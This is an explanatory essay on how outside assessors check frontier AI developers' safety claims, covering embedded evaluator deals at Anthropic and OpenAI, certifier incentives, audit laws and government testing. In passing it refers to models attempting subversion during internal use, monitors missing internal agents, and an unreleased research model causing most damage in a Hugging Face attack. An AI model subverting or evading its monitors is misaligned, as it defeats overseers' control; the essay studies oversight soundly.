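Anthropic and OpenAI were less generous in negotiations than in their speeches. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, as late as 5 October, both companies sought strict control over what evaluators could publish. By 8 October, Anthropic's position had apparently softened in some of its talks. Anthropic replied that this description didn't fit all of its discussions, and that its previous evaluators had controlled their own conclusions and what they published. OpenAI said it was asking only to remove confidential information, not to approve the full text of reports.

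### What the agreements allow

Anthropic announced its terms with METR on 15 October, and OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors on 16 November. The table compares three of these arrangements, using what the parties have made public.

| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and Apollo | OpenAI and Transluce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
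| Access | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams have | Records and models that bear on the four agreed claims | A handful of models, chosen tests, old transcripts and safety documents |
| Off limits | Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Whatever OpenAI withholds for technical, security or intellectual property reasons | Anything else, unless OpenAI grants a request |
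| Grounds for redaction | Narrowly defined categories | Confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Can the assessor disclose redactions? | Yes, and dispute them in public | Yes, and explain how they affect its conclusions | Yes, if they meaningfully affected its conclusions |
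| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | Staff whom OpenAI has approved | No rule in its announcement |

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company wants evaluators to understand its systems as well as it does. METR's team has Anthropic laptops and office space. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that the company compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners permanently inside the largest banks. The comparison makes the arrangement look slightly stronger than it is, because METR is there at Anthropic's invitation, while a bank can't ask its examiners to leave.

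The November report on acceleration was not a test of the October terms. McCandlish described that work as separate from the embedding programme, and Anthropic could redact any non-public information from it. The October terms allow much narrower redactions. Under them, Anthropic might have found it harder to justify removing most of the report's best evidence, although some of it could presumably have counted as model architecture.

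METR is also the only assessor with this much freedom at Anthropic, which is setting up three tiers of access and has METR in the highest. An assessor in the lowest tier investigates a narrow question and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. An assessor in the middle tier gets more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that it can dispute publicly. SecureBio, the nonprofit that wrote the virology test OpenAI used on Astra, is in the lowest tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report, and Anthropic must approve the review before it is published. Anthropic says it may give SecureBio more freedom afterwards.

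OpenAI has divided the work by subject. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the assessors will examine model alignment, safeguards and monitoring. Apollo's share is its four claims about subversion. METR will look for bad behaviour that OpenAI's own tests and monitors missed in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model learns from rewards. METR can set its own priorities within that run. Transluce will review OpenAI's alignment tests and try to establish how well they capture behaviour such as deception and manipulation.

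Goodfire, the fourth firm, studies how models work internally. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that the "primary audience" for Goodfire's work is OpenAI's own researchers, although Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it is closer to expert help than to an outside check.

Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, even though it will have access to at least one. This restriction is serious because an unreleased research model did most of the damage in the Hugging Face attack. Transluce's full findings will go to the board's Safety and Security Committee, so the directors should at least hear about any problem with an internal model. Transluce can also take disputes over access or redactions to the committee. It will be up to the directors to act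 on findings that can't be published.

### When an employee tells an assessor something

Apollo can't publish information from a conversation with an OpenAI employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI calls the confirmation an "attestation". If OpenAI declines to give one, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor missed a third of the internal agents for two weeks in October. Apollo could ask for the monitoring records and, if they confirmed the engineer's account, publish the finding based on them. If the records were outside the agreed scope, Apollo could ask OpenAI for an attestation. OpenAI might confirm the account, perhaps adding that the agents were doing harmless work. Or it might refuse, and Apollo would report that OpenAI had declined to confirm a statement relevant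 to the third claim. Readers wouldn't learn what the engineer had said, but they would know there was something to ask about.

This rule has some merit. An employee can be mistaken or repeat a rumour about another team, and OpenAI could fairly object if such a remark appeared as a finding. An attestation also makes the company responsible for the statement, which is more useful to an investigator than an anonymous quotation. However, if the company refuses to attest to a statement, readers would have trouble telling whether the employee was wrong, the matter was confidential or the answer was embarrassing.

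### Whether OpenAI has kept Altman's promise

Critics say that these terms fall well short of employee-like access. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that the assessors have very narrow scopes and that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees. None can read OpenAI's internal Slack. She asked people to imagine an employee who had no Slack and could discuss the company only with approved colleagues.

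Her objection concerns information as well as status, because staff can tell an assessor which questions it has failed to ask. Under Apollo's terms, if an employee who isn't on the approved list approaches the team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. The person with the most worrying information may be the least likely to speak once the employer knows about the meeting. Apollo can suggest people to interview, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, but it can only suggest people it knows about.

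Tomek Korbak used to work at OpenAI, where he was the technical contact for the outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack. He wrote that the new programme contradicts Altman's pledge and treats auditors like contractors hired for particular tasks, according to Pravda.ru's *Independent researchers claim OpenAI communication protocols hinder deep safety audits*, a rewrite of the NPR story.

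Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors and the questions they will study, and points out that OpenAI did this voluntarily. He still thinks the programme doesn't meet Altman's commitment. He also notes that OpenAI linked the programme to the White House Accord without mentioning the 12 September pledge, which he reads as a possible retreat to an easier promise.

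The critics are right on the plain meaning of the words. Transluce writes that its access "is not comparable to" that of an employee. OpenAI's main defence is that this is a beginning. Its spokesperson, Gaby Raila, told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that OpenAI expects to deepen the relationships over time. The company also says assessors can ask to speak to staff who aren't on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, says the assessors are getting deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, chosen because they matter most for the claims under review.

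A narrow scope also has advantages. A team of six can investigate the claim "Models have not attempted subversion during internal use" in four months, and readers can interpret the answer. A team with access to the whole company but no particular question might produce a long report that reaches no clear conclusion. Ideally, assessors would have a few definite claims to test and the freedom to follow up anything strange. METR has close to this within the single training run it will examine at OpenAI.

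According to Reuters, the companies' main worry is that assessors will carry secrets to a rival. This is plausible, because METR now has people working inside Anthropic and an agreement with OpenAI, and each company would like to know how the other trains its models. The measures under discussion in October included having employees watch the assessors work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

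That worry justifies requiring laptops to stay in the building, and probably some limits on what an assessor can read about model architecture. It is a weaker reason to let the company choose whom assessors interview. An approved list reduces the chance that an assessor hears about unrelated projects, but a confidentiality agreement and a right to redact already protect most of what might slip out. Anthropic, which has similar secrets and competes for the same customers, chose to let METR's team hear more and to control a narrower set of facts at publication. OpenAI may yet move in that direction. It and Transluce intend to follow their pilot in early 2027 with a fuller assessment and broader access, but they haven't settled the details.

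## When an assessor's word can be trusted

A legislator who can't check a company's claim about its safeguards can rely on an assessor who has checked it. But then she has to decide whether to believe the assessor, who may depend on the company for money, access or a future job. The assessment helps her only if she has better reason to trust the assessor than to trust the company.

### What a pass is worth

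Suppose 80 of 100 developers have adequate safeguards, and an assessor examines all 100. She passes 76 of the 80 (95 per cent) and wrongly passes 2 of the other 20 (10 per cent). Of the 78 developers that pass, 76 have adequate safeguards. A reader who was 80 per cent confident in a developer's safeguards before the assessment should therefore be about 97 per cent confident after a pass.

A more lenient assessor also passes 76 of the adequate developers, but wrongly passes 12 of the inadequate ones (60 per cent). Then 76 of its 88 passes are deserved, so a pass should raise the reader's confidence only from 80 to about 86 per cent.

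| | Careful assessor | Lenient assessor |
|---|---|---|
| Inadequate safeguards wrongly passed | 10% | 60% |
| Confidence after a pass, starting from 80% | 97% | 86% |
| Confidence after a pass, starting from 50% | 90% | 61% |
| Confidence after a fail, starting from 80% | 18% | 33% |

The two assessors could write identical reports. To tell the assessors apart, a reader would need to know how often each one misses bad safeguards, and nobody has a list of bad safeguards to test them on. A reader who thinks an assessor is equally likely to be either kind should be about 92 per cent confident in the safeguards after a pass.

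Readers can't observe an assessor's error rate, so they have to infer it from the assessor's skill, access and incentives. Of the three, economists have studied incentives in the most detail, mainly those of certifiers and credit-rating agencies.

### Certifiers and their customers

Alessandro Lizzeri, in *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (1999), considered a certifier that can measure quality perfectly, charges sellers and has no competitors. He found that it would reveal only whether a product met a minimal standard, possibly one that every product meets.

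Suppose sellers have products worth anything from nothing to $1 million, with every value equally likely, and buyers pay what they expect a product to be worth. A certifier charges just under $500,000 and gives a certificate to anyone who pays. If buyers assume that a product without a certificate is worthless, every seller pays, because a certificate raises the price from nothing to the average of $500,000. Buyers learn nothing from the certificate about what a product is worth, and the certifier takes nearly all the sellers' revenue.

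If the certifier published each product's exact value, sellers of poor products wouldn't pay. Its best fee would then be $250,000. Only the better half of sellers would pay that, so the certifier would earn an average of $125,000 per seller, a quarter of what it earns by revealing nothing.

In a future market for AI safety certificates, every developer might want one because not having one would look suspicious, even if the certificate contained almost no information about safety. But Lizzeri found that competition between certifiers can lead them to reveal everything they know.

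But competition also lets a seller choose among opinions. Vasiliki Skreta and Laura Veldkamp (2009) studied this in *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity*, prompted by the inflated ratings of mortgage-backed securities before the 2008 financial crisis. In their model, every rating agency is honest, but published ratings are still too high because issuers publish only the best ones and investors don't fully allow for this. The problem is worse for complex assets, because agencies disagree more about them and issuers have more to gain by shopping around.

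Suppose a developer can go to three careful assessors in turn and publish only a pass. If the assessors' mistakes are independent, a developer with inadequate safeguards will get at least one pass 27 per cent of the time (1 − 0.9³), compared with 10 per cent with a single assessor. About one published pass in 16 is then wrong, up from one in 39, although no assessor has become less careful. If all three always made the same mistakes, the developer would gain nothing by trying more than one. Frontier models are complex enough that assessors can reach different conclusions about them. For example, Irregular's tests and OpenAI's own gave different results on whether GPT-6 Astra could break into fully hardened targets.

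*The Credit Ratings Game* (Patrick Bolton, Xavier Freixas and Joel Shapiro, 2012) does not assume that rating agencies are honest. In its model, agencies weigh the fee for a flattering rating against the damage to their reputation if the asset fails. Suppose a flattering report earns an assessor $2 million and exposure would cost it $20 million in future business. Flattery is then profitable if the chance of exposure is below 10 per cent. The chance may be much smaller for an assessor of catastrophic risk, because inadequate safeguards can go years without causing a disaster.

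In the model built by Bolton and his co-authors, ratings inflate most when many investors take them at face value. Two agencies can also serve investors worse than one, because issuers can shop between them. Bolton and his co-authors considered requiring issuers to pay in advance, whatever the rating, and agencies to publish every rating. Neither measure would be enough alone, because payment in advance removes the agency's reason to flatter the issuer, while full publication stops the issuer from hiding bad ratings.

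### The Gujarat experiment

The Indian state of Gujarat requires factories that could pollute heavily to have a private auditor measure their emissions every year. Factories used to choose and pay their own auditors, and could hire somebody else the next year.

Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013) tested an alternative with the state's pollution regulator and reported the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Over two years, they kept about half of 473 factories on the old system and moved the rest, which they picked at random, to a new one with three main changes:

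- *Assignment*: the researchers assigned auditors to factories at random.
- *Payment*: a central fund paid auditors a fixed fee, set high enough to cover proper measurements.
- *Back-checks*: independent engineers repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements, and the auditors knew this could happen.

In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

The old system had largely stopped working. Auditors reported a suspicious number of readings just below the legal limit. For particulates, a kind of air pollution, they reported that 7 per cent of factories were over the limit, when the true figure was 59 per cent. If all of that 7 per cent were over, 52 of every 93 factories that passed should have failed, and a pass would have raised the chance that a factory was within the limit from 41 to just 44 per cent. These auditors were worse than the lenient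 assessor above, since they wrongly passed about 88 per cent of the factories that were over the limit.

Under the new system, auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. Some of them worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come simply from replacing dishonest people with honest ones.

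The factories responded by cutting their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations on average, a modest reduction relative to the usual differences between factories. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which had the most to fear from the regulator. If the regulator had never punished anyone, more truthful audits might not have reduced emissions at all.

The experiment tested the changes together, so it doesn't show how much each contributed. Factory emissions are also much easier to audit than AI safeguards. The law sets a limit, an instrument measures the emissions, and a second engineer can repeat the measurement. An assessor deciding whether OpenAI's training encouraged a model to undermine its controls has no such limit or instrument, although someone else could rerun some of the tests behind the decision.

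### Auditors after Enron

Enron, an American energy company, hid debts and exaggerated its profits until it went bankrupt in December 2001. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen had approved its accounts. In 2000, Enron paid Andersen $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting and other work.

Those fees were only about half a per cent of Andersen's worldwide revenue, so the firm as a whole had far more to lose from a scandal than it could gain by pleasing Enron. But much of the success of the partners who handled the account depended on that one client. Andersen collapsed in 2002. A firm's reputation does not protect readers if the people who write the report have different incentives from the firm.

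That year, the US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. It banned auditors from selling most consulting to the companies they audit, and put independent directors rather than managers in charge of hiring auditors. The partner who leads an audit must hand it over after five years. An audit firm also cannot audit a company whose chief executive or finance chief worked on that audit for the firm within the previous year.

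The Act also ended a system in which the profession largely policed itself. It created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit corporation supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The PCAOB registers audit firms, sets standards, inspects samples of their work, and can fine firms or ban them. It inspects the largest firms every year. Companies still pay their own auditors, so the reform relies on inspections to counter the incentive this creates.

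The record since then is mixed. PCAOB inspectors found that in 46 per cent of the audits they reviewed in 2023, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence for at least part of its opinion. This suggests that paid auditors cut corners even when they know that somebody may inspect their work. The accounts in those audits were not necessarily wrong, though, and the sample isn't representative, because inspectors deliberately pick many of the riskier audits.

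The accounting firm KPMG hired people from its overseer, the PCAOB, and obtained confidential lists of the audits that inspectors planned to examine. Its staff could then improve the files before the inspections. The SEC fined KPMG $50 million in 2019.

Financial auditing has several advantages that AI auditing lacks, though people who want AI audits often cite it as the model. Accountants have spent generations agreeing on what counts as profit or debt, while AI companies each write their own thresholds for danger. Accounting frauds also tend to come out when the cash runs out, and investors who lost money can then sue. A large financial auditing firm can afford to lose a client because it has thousands of other possible clients, while an assessor of frontier AI has perhaps half a dozen in total.

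AI assessments also have different readers from financial audits. Sarbanes-Oxley could have independent directors hire auditors because directors represent shareholders, the main victims of false accounts. Most victims of an AI catastrophe would not be the developer's shareholders. A board that chose its own AI assessor might sincerely want to know about the risks to the company and still care too little about the risks to everyone else.

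### Who pays AI assessors, and who picks them

METR, which has the deepest access of any assessor at Anthropic, does not accept compensation for its risk assessments. METR writes on its website that it runs on donations and has not accepted funding from AI companies. It also refuses donations made by employees of frontier developers or at their direction. A small part of its income comes from a contract to help the European AI Office assess loss-of-control risks.

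AI companies give METR "significant free tokens", which METR uses for evaluations, research and engineering. Tokens are the units of text that a model reads or writes, and customers normally pay for them. METR could in principle buy tokens if a company stopped providing them, but it could not buy access to unreleased models and internal records, because nobody sells that access.

An assessor might also want to please its donors. METR's backers include foundations, individuals and the UK's AI Security Institute, and many of them probably give because they already worry about advanced AI. Suppose an assessor who wanted to please such donors failed 30 per cent of adequate safeguards and 95 per cent of inadequate ones. A reader who was 80 per cent confident in the safeguards before the assessment should still be 56 per cent confident after a fail from this assessor, compared with 18 per cent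 after a fail from the careful assessor. METR's record doesn't fit this pattern very well, because METR has agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's models was low.

Apollo Research takes a different view of payment. In *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), it says that evaluators "should be fairly compensated for their work", as in larger and more established industries. There is a good argument for this, because the number of free assessments is limited by what donors choose to fund. But a firm that depends on fees from a few developers has the incentives that Bolton and his co-authors described.

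The developer chooses its assessors, whoever pays them. Anthropic decided which assessors would get which tier of access, and OpenAI chose its four. In an older statement on its website, quoted in *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, METR called formal arrangements and access commitments important and added, "We do not yet have such arrangements". METR now has published terms with Anthropic, but a company that volunteered to let an assessor in can decline to invite it back.

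This gives even unpaid assessors a reason to be gentle. METR and Redwood Research admitted to this kind of worry in their report on the Hugging Face attack. Another assessor might feel the same pressure without mentioning or noticing it.

### Staff and size

The people best able to find a flaw in a developer's training methods have often worked for a developer, or could. Elizabeth Barnes, METR's founder, writes that METR has to compete with frontier companies for staff. Its researchers need to understand arguments that increasingly depend on details of how a company trained its models.

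Barnes used to work at OpenAI herself. In a comment on an online forum, she says she sold all her OpenAI shares to reduce any real or apparent conflict of interest with METR's work. When she left OpenAI, she also signed an agreement that included a promise not to disparage the company, but she has since had legal advice that the agreement is unlikely to be enforceable. Selling shares removes a financial interest, but friendships and habits of thought formed at a company are harder to get rid of.

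Moves from assessors to developers may matter more than moves the other way. An assessor who hopes to work at Anthropic next year has a reason to be agreeable now, and she may never apply, so no record of job changes would reveal it. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people moving either way between the industry and its auditors. A year's wait would make it harder for a developer to reward a favourable assessment with a job. It would also make assessment organisations less attractive employers, and they already struggle to match what developers offer.

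METR's website lists 25 technical staff, besides its leadership. Six people from METR are working inside Anthropic. Teams of that size at all six companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence would require 36 people with similar skills. A single study of acceleration at Anthropic kept some of METR's staff busy for eleven weeks.

The shortage of assessors affects trust as well as how much gets assessed. A company that dislikes one assessor can't easily replace it with another of the same quality, which gives a respected assessor some bargaining power. But when only a few groups can do the work, they review one another's methods, share staff and carry out investigations together, so when two of them agree, their opinions may not be fully independent.

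### What Illinois and California have enacted

Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to the law firm Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) copies most of its definitions and reporting duties from California and New York. From 2028, it also requires every large frontier developer to hire a third party each year to audit its compliance.

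The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the results. The developer must give the auditor access to all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published, but may require the auditor to read them on the premises and forbid notes or copies. The report must name the people who did the audit and describe their methods, the information they reviewed and any conflicts of interest. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

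The auditor checks whether the developer has followed the section of the Act on safety frameworks and transparency, not whether its models are safe, so a company with an undemanding framework could pass easily. But that section also bans materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so an auditor who found that a system card contradicted internal test results would have grounds to report a violation. The duty to report incidents to the state is in a different section, so the auditor doesn't have to check whether the company reported them all.

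A developer in Illinois could still shop around for a lenient auditor. The Act doesn't assign auditors or set a minimum term for them, so a developer can replace a strict one after a year. It also requires publication only of reports that the company receives. If an audit were going badly, a company might end the contract before there was a report and start again with someone else. It would have to finish the new audit in time, since a company that fails to have an audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million, or $3 million for later violations.

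Even the state receives only a redacted copy of the report. The attorney general can sue over a violation, but may not know about one if the company has blacked out the relevant paragraph as a trade secret.

California enacted two laws on auditors in September 2026 but still doesn't require frontier developers to use an auditor. The first, *AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026), sets up a public register. From 2029, nobody may sell or carry out an audit of an AI system's compliance with state law without registering. METR's risk assessments probably don't count as such audits, since they aren't meant to establish whether a company has complied with a statute.

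Registered auditors may not audit their own work, or any company if their relationship with it would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. They can't assign an audit to anyone who, within the past 12 months, had a material role at the company in what is being audited. Their reports must list any important gaps in the evidence or access they received. Members of the public can report misconduct to the state, which can remove an auditor from the register.

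An earlier version of AB 1405 would have barred auditors from taking a job at a company within 12 months of auditing it. The final law only stops individuals from seeking or accepting such a job while they are taking part in the audit, so an auditor could apply to the company as soon as their work on the audit ends. Licensed accountants who follow their own profession's standards are exempt from these independence rules.

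The second Californian law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), creates a higher status, "independent verification organisation", for auditors with demonstrated expertise in AI risk. The state's Government Operations Agency has until 2028 to write the criteria for this status and the procedures for suspending it. These organisations may accept payment at market rates from the companies they assess, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. The Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the law, calls it a voluntary framework.

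| | Illinois SB 315 | California AB 1405 | California SB 813 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main effect | Annual audits of large frontier developers | A compulsory register of compliance auditors | A state designation for expert auditors |
| Timing | From 2028 | From 2029 | Criteria due by 2028 |
| Must developers hire an auditor? | Yes | No | No |
| Who can pay the auditor? | The developer, but not according to results | The developer, if the pay is reasonable | The developer, at market rates and not according to results |
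| Rules on staff who change sides | Disclosure of conflicts | No job-seeking during the audit, and a 12-month wait for some former employees | Left to the agency |

Earlier drafts of SB 813 were more ambitious. According to the version history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), under an early draft, if a designated body had certified a developer's model, courts would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person could show otherwise. That would have given companies a strong reason to seek certification, but also made a lenient certifier extremely valuable. Under the final law, an audit is relevant evidence in a lawsuit but doesn't decide the case. A later draft, which the California State Assembly analysed, would have set up a state commission to publish audit standards. Legislators removed that too, and left the job to the existing agency.

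The three laws include none of the main changes that the researchers made in Gujarat. Companies choose their own auditors and pay them directly, and no official routinely repeats a sample of their work.

Businesses have also objected to the register. At a hearing on AB 1405, reported by Citizen Portal, a representative of the California Chamber of Commerce called it "premature", arguing that the field has no objective standards for judging an auditor's quality and that a register without them would breed distrust. A supporter replied in effect that businesses could not function without audited accounts. Both have a point. Accounting standards developed alongside auditing rather than before it, but people may take a registration number as a sign of competence when it shows mainly that the auditor filled in a form and paid a fee. AB 1405 requires the state to publish a statement that registration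 is not an endorsement, but few readers of an audit report will see it.

### Changing who hires the auditor

The most direct way to reduce a client's influence over its auditor is to end the client's control over the auditor's pay. Large developers could pay into a common fund in proportion to their revenue, and the fund would pay the auditors. Illinois already charges large developers a share of the cost of administering its Act, so a method of collection exists. If a six-person audit team costs $3 million a year, that is 0.6 per cent of revenue for a company just above the Act's $500 million threshold, and much less for the leading developers.

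If the developers ran the fund together, they might prefer undemanding auditors, just as each would separately. If a government ran it, officials could cut the auditors' funding when their findings were inconvenient, or direct them to investigate a company that had fallen out of favour. Drawing money from several sources would reduce both risks. Pooling money also doesn't solve the problem of access, which matters more than fees to a group like METR.

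If a third party assigned assessors and the law required companies to admit them, assessors would no longer need to be invited back. Gujarat could assign auditors at random because it had many who were qualified to measure smoke at any factory. In AI, a specialist in biological weapons can't fill in for one in model deception, and a company may have good reason to refuse someone who was inside its closest rival a month earlier. A regulator might instead let a developer reject one or two names from a short list. This would be less independent than random assignment but still much harder to exploit than letting the developer choose freely.

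Brundage and colleagues propose "standardized terms of engagement" to stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors. They also propose accreditation for auditors and a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" like the PCAOB. This body could revoke a bad auditor's accreditation, and the government would give final approval to its standards. They want it to be able to change its methods as quickly as the industry changes.

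An overseer would have to recruit from the same small group of experts as the assessors and the developers, and the KPMG case shows what can happen when an overseer's staff leave. If the overseer wrote detailed rules too early, auditors might spend their time proving that they had followed the rules instead of looking for new problems.

Even so, an overseer could measure how often an assessor is wrong, which no reader can do. It could repeat a random sample of the assessor's tests, as the engineers did in Gujarat. It could also arrange for a developer to plant flaws in a copy of its monitoring system, such as an agent the monitor doesn't cover, and count how many the assessor finds.

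If an assessor found 18 of 20 planted flaws, her miss rate would be 10 per cent, the same as the false-pass rate of the careful assessor in the first example. But with so few trials, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 32 per cent. The overseer would need many more planted flaws, spread over several years and similar to accidental ones. The overseer would also have to keep the assessor from working out which assignments were tests, because she would probably look harder in those.

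## Checks that do not rely on a hired assessor

People a developer hasn't hired can also check its claims. Officials can test models, researchers can test the commercially available ones, and employees can report what they have seen. Cryptography can be used to prove a few facts without anyone vouching for them. If these checks were good enough, a reader wouldn't need a hired assessor or have to worry about who pays her.

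### Government testers

The UK's AISI is part of a government ministry, so it doesn't need fees from developers. A government can also give its testers classified information about weapons, which nonprofits and most company staff don't have. That makes AISI well placed to check a claim like "this model gives no meaningful help with a nerve agent".

However, no British law requires developers to show AISI their unreleased models, so it sees them only when developers agree. Its findings on a new model often reach the public through the developer's system card, as they did for Astra and Mythos 5, although AISI also publishes research itself. The British government also wants AI companies to invest in the country. In February 2025, it announced a partnership with Anthropic on the same day it changed the institute's name from AI Safety Institute. There is little sign that this has made AISI lenient,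 since its results were among the least flattering in both system cards.

The American equivalent has less money and more political trouble. It began under President Biden as another AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and then, by October 2026, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). By May it had voluntary testing agreements with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, according to *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026). It works mostly on national security risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, so it wouldn't help a reader who wants to know how a model handles conversations about self-harm.

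CAISSI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, an Associated Press story in La Nación. If a six-person team costs $3 million, the budget would pay for three teams and leave $1 million for everything else. In April 2026, the administration hired a director and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months (Stanciuc, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*, 2026). The head of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISSI's parent body, is now also CAISSI's acting director.

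CAISSI has stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular AI systems perform, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, said that CAISSI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics worry that the White House could alter or mute findings to suit the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring CAISSI more prominence and perhaps more money. The missing reports are the firmer complaint, because the critics didn't point to any finding that had been changed. Without published reports, the public can't learn what CAISSI found, though officials can still act on it.

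CAISSI still publishes methods. On 24 November, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) asked for comments on draft guidance about measuring uplift, which is how much a model adds to what a person could do alone. In October, Scale AI released a chemistry test it had built with CAISSI. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes 600 questions with both harmless and dangerous uses. Scale tested about 30 leading models and found that they usually answered even the questions they recognised as possibly dangerous. Scale keeps the questions private so that models can't learn them in training, which makes the results more reliable but harder for outsiders to check.

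The most sensitive federal testing is even less visible. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, sets up a classified process for measuring models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. The government asks participating developers for up to 30 days' access to any model above a secret threshold before they release it to selected partners. The White House finalised its framework for this voluntary testing in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

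Classifying a test of hacking ability makes sense, since its questions might describe real weaknesses. But the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that this leaves nobody with the right expertise to catch mistakes. It suggests bringing in federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which already have secure buildings and don't depend on developers for money. That would put a third party back into a process meant to work without one, although the government, rather than the developer, would choose that party.

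Hatheway objects that a review with no consequences isn't oversight, however rigorous the tests. A developer that dislikes CAISSI's findings can release the model anyway and can stop sharing models altogether. The European Commission has more power because it can demand access and order a withdrawal. The White House has mostly asked companies to find their own checkers. According to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), the companies that signed the White House Accord have promised to hire outside auditors by the end of the year. They also want an independent committee to meet by 31 January 2027 to judge whether they are complying with it.

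### Researchers with an ordinary account

Anyone who buys access to a released model can repeat some of its developer's tests, such as counting how often the model refuses to write ransomware. The developer doesn't choose or pay these testers, or see a draft of their findings.

This works partly because there are many researchers. Suppose 20 groups could each test a particular claim, and each has only a 10 per cent chance of doing so. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9^20, or 88 per cent. A company therefore runs a real risk of being caught when it publishes a false claim about a product on sale, even if it doesn't know who might test it. Readers also don't have to trust any single group, because another can repeat the work.

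A safety researcher often has to do things that a developer's terms of service forbid, such as trying to get past the safeguards. The company may close her account, and she may fear a lawsuit. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre and colleagues (2024) ask developers to promise not to sue people who do research in good faith and report flaws responsibly, and not to suspend their accounts. The second promise matters because a researcher who has lost her account can't finish the work, even if nobody sues her.

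Criminals could pose as researchers to claim the protection of a safe harbour. Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities or other independent bodies could vet applicants, which would also stop a company from approving only researchers it favours. In their report to California's governor, Bommasani and colleagues recommended safe harbours for outside evaluators and protections for whistleblowers. The legislature included the whistleblower protections in SB 53 but not the safe harbours.

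A safe harbour wouldn't help researchers check claims about things customers can't access. OpenAI ran the honeypot test on Astra without its production safeguards, so a customer who repeated the test would be testing a different system. Customers also can't read a model's raw chain of thought or replay OpenAI's internal coding tasks. Researchers can study a model more deeply if its developer lets people download it, but the leading American developers don't release their best models that way.

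Money limits replication too. Hatheway writes that companies own nearly 80 per cent of the world's AI computing power and that nearly 70 per cent of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector. She proposes a network of institutes at universities and nonprofits with their own computers and stable funding. With proper access, these institutes could test models before and after release. Unless a law gave them that access, they would have to ask developers for it, as METR does.

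### What employees know

Staff can see things that customers and raters can't. According to a letter from twenty House Democrats, two OpenAI employees warned executives months before the attack on Hugging Face that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models in testing. Executives allegedly replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*, notes that the letter took this from The New York Times, so the account is third-hand. If it is true, at least two employees knew about the monitoring gap before the attack.

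SB 53 protects employees who report safety concerns if their job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for reporting a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law, to the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with the power to act on it. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe the report is true but doesn't have to be right. Large developers must also have an anonymous internal channel, give the person who made the report monthly updates on the investigation, and pass reports to directors at least once a quarter.

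An employee can sue over retaliation. If she shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons. This helps employees a great deal, because they rarely have documents that record why managers wanted to dismiss them.

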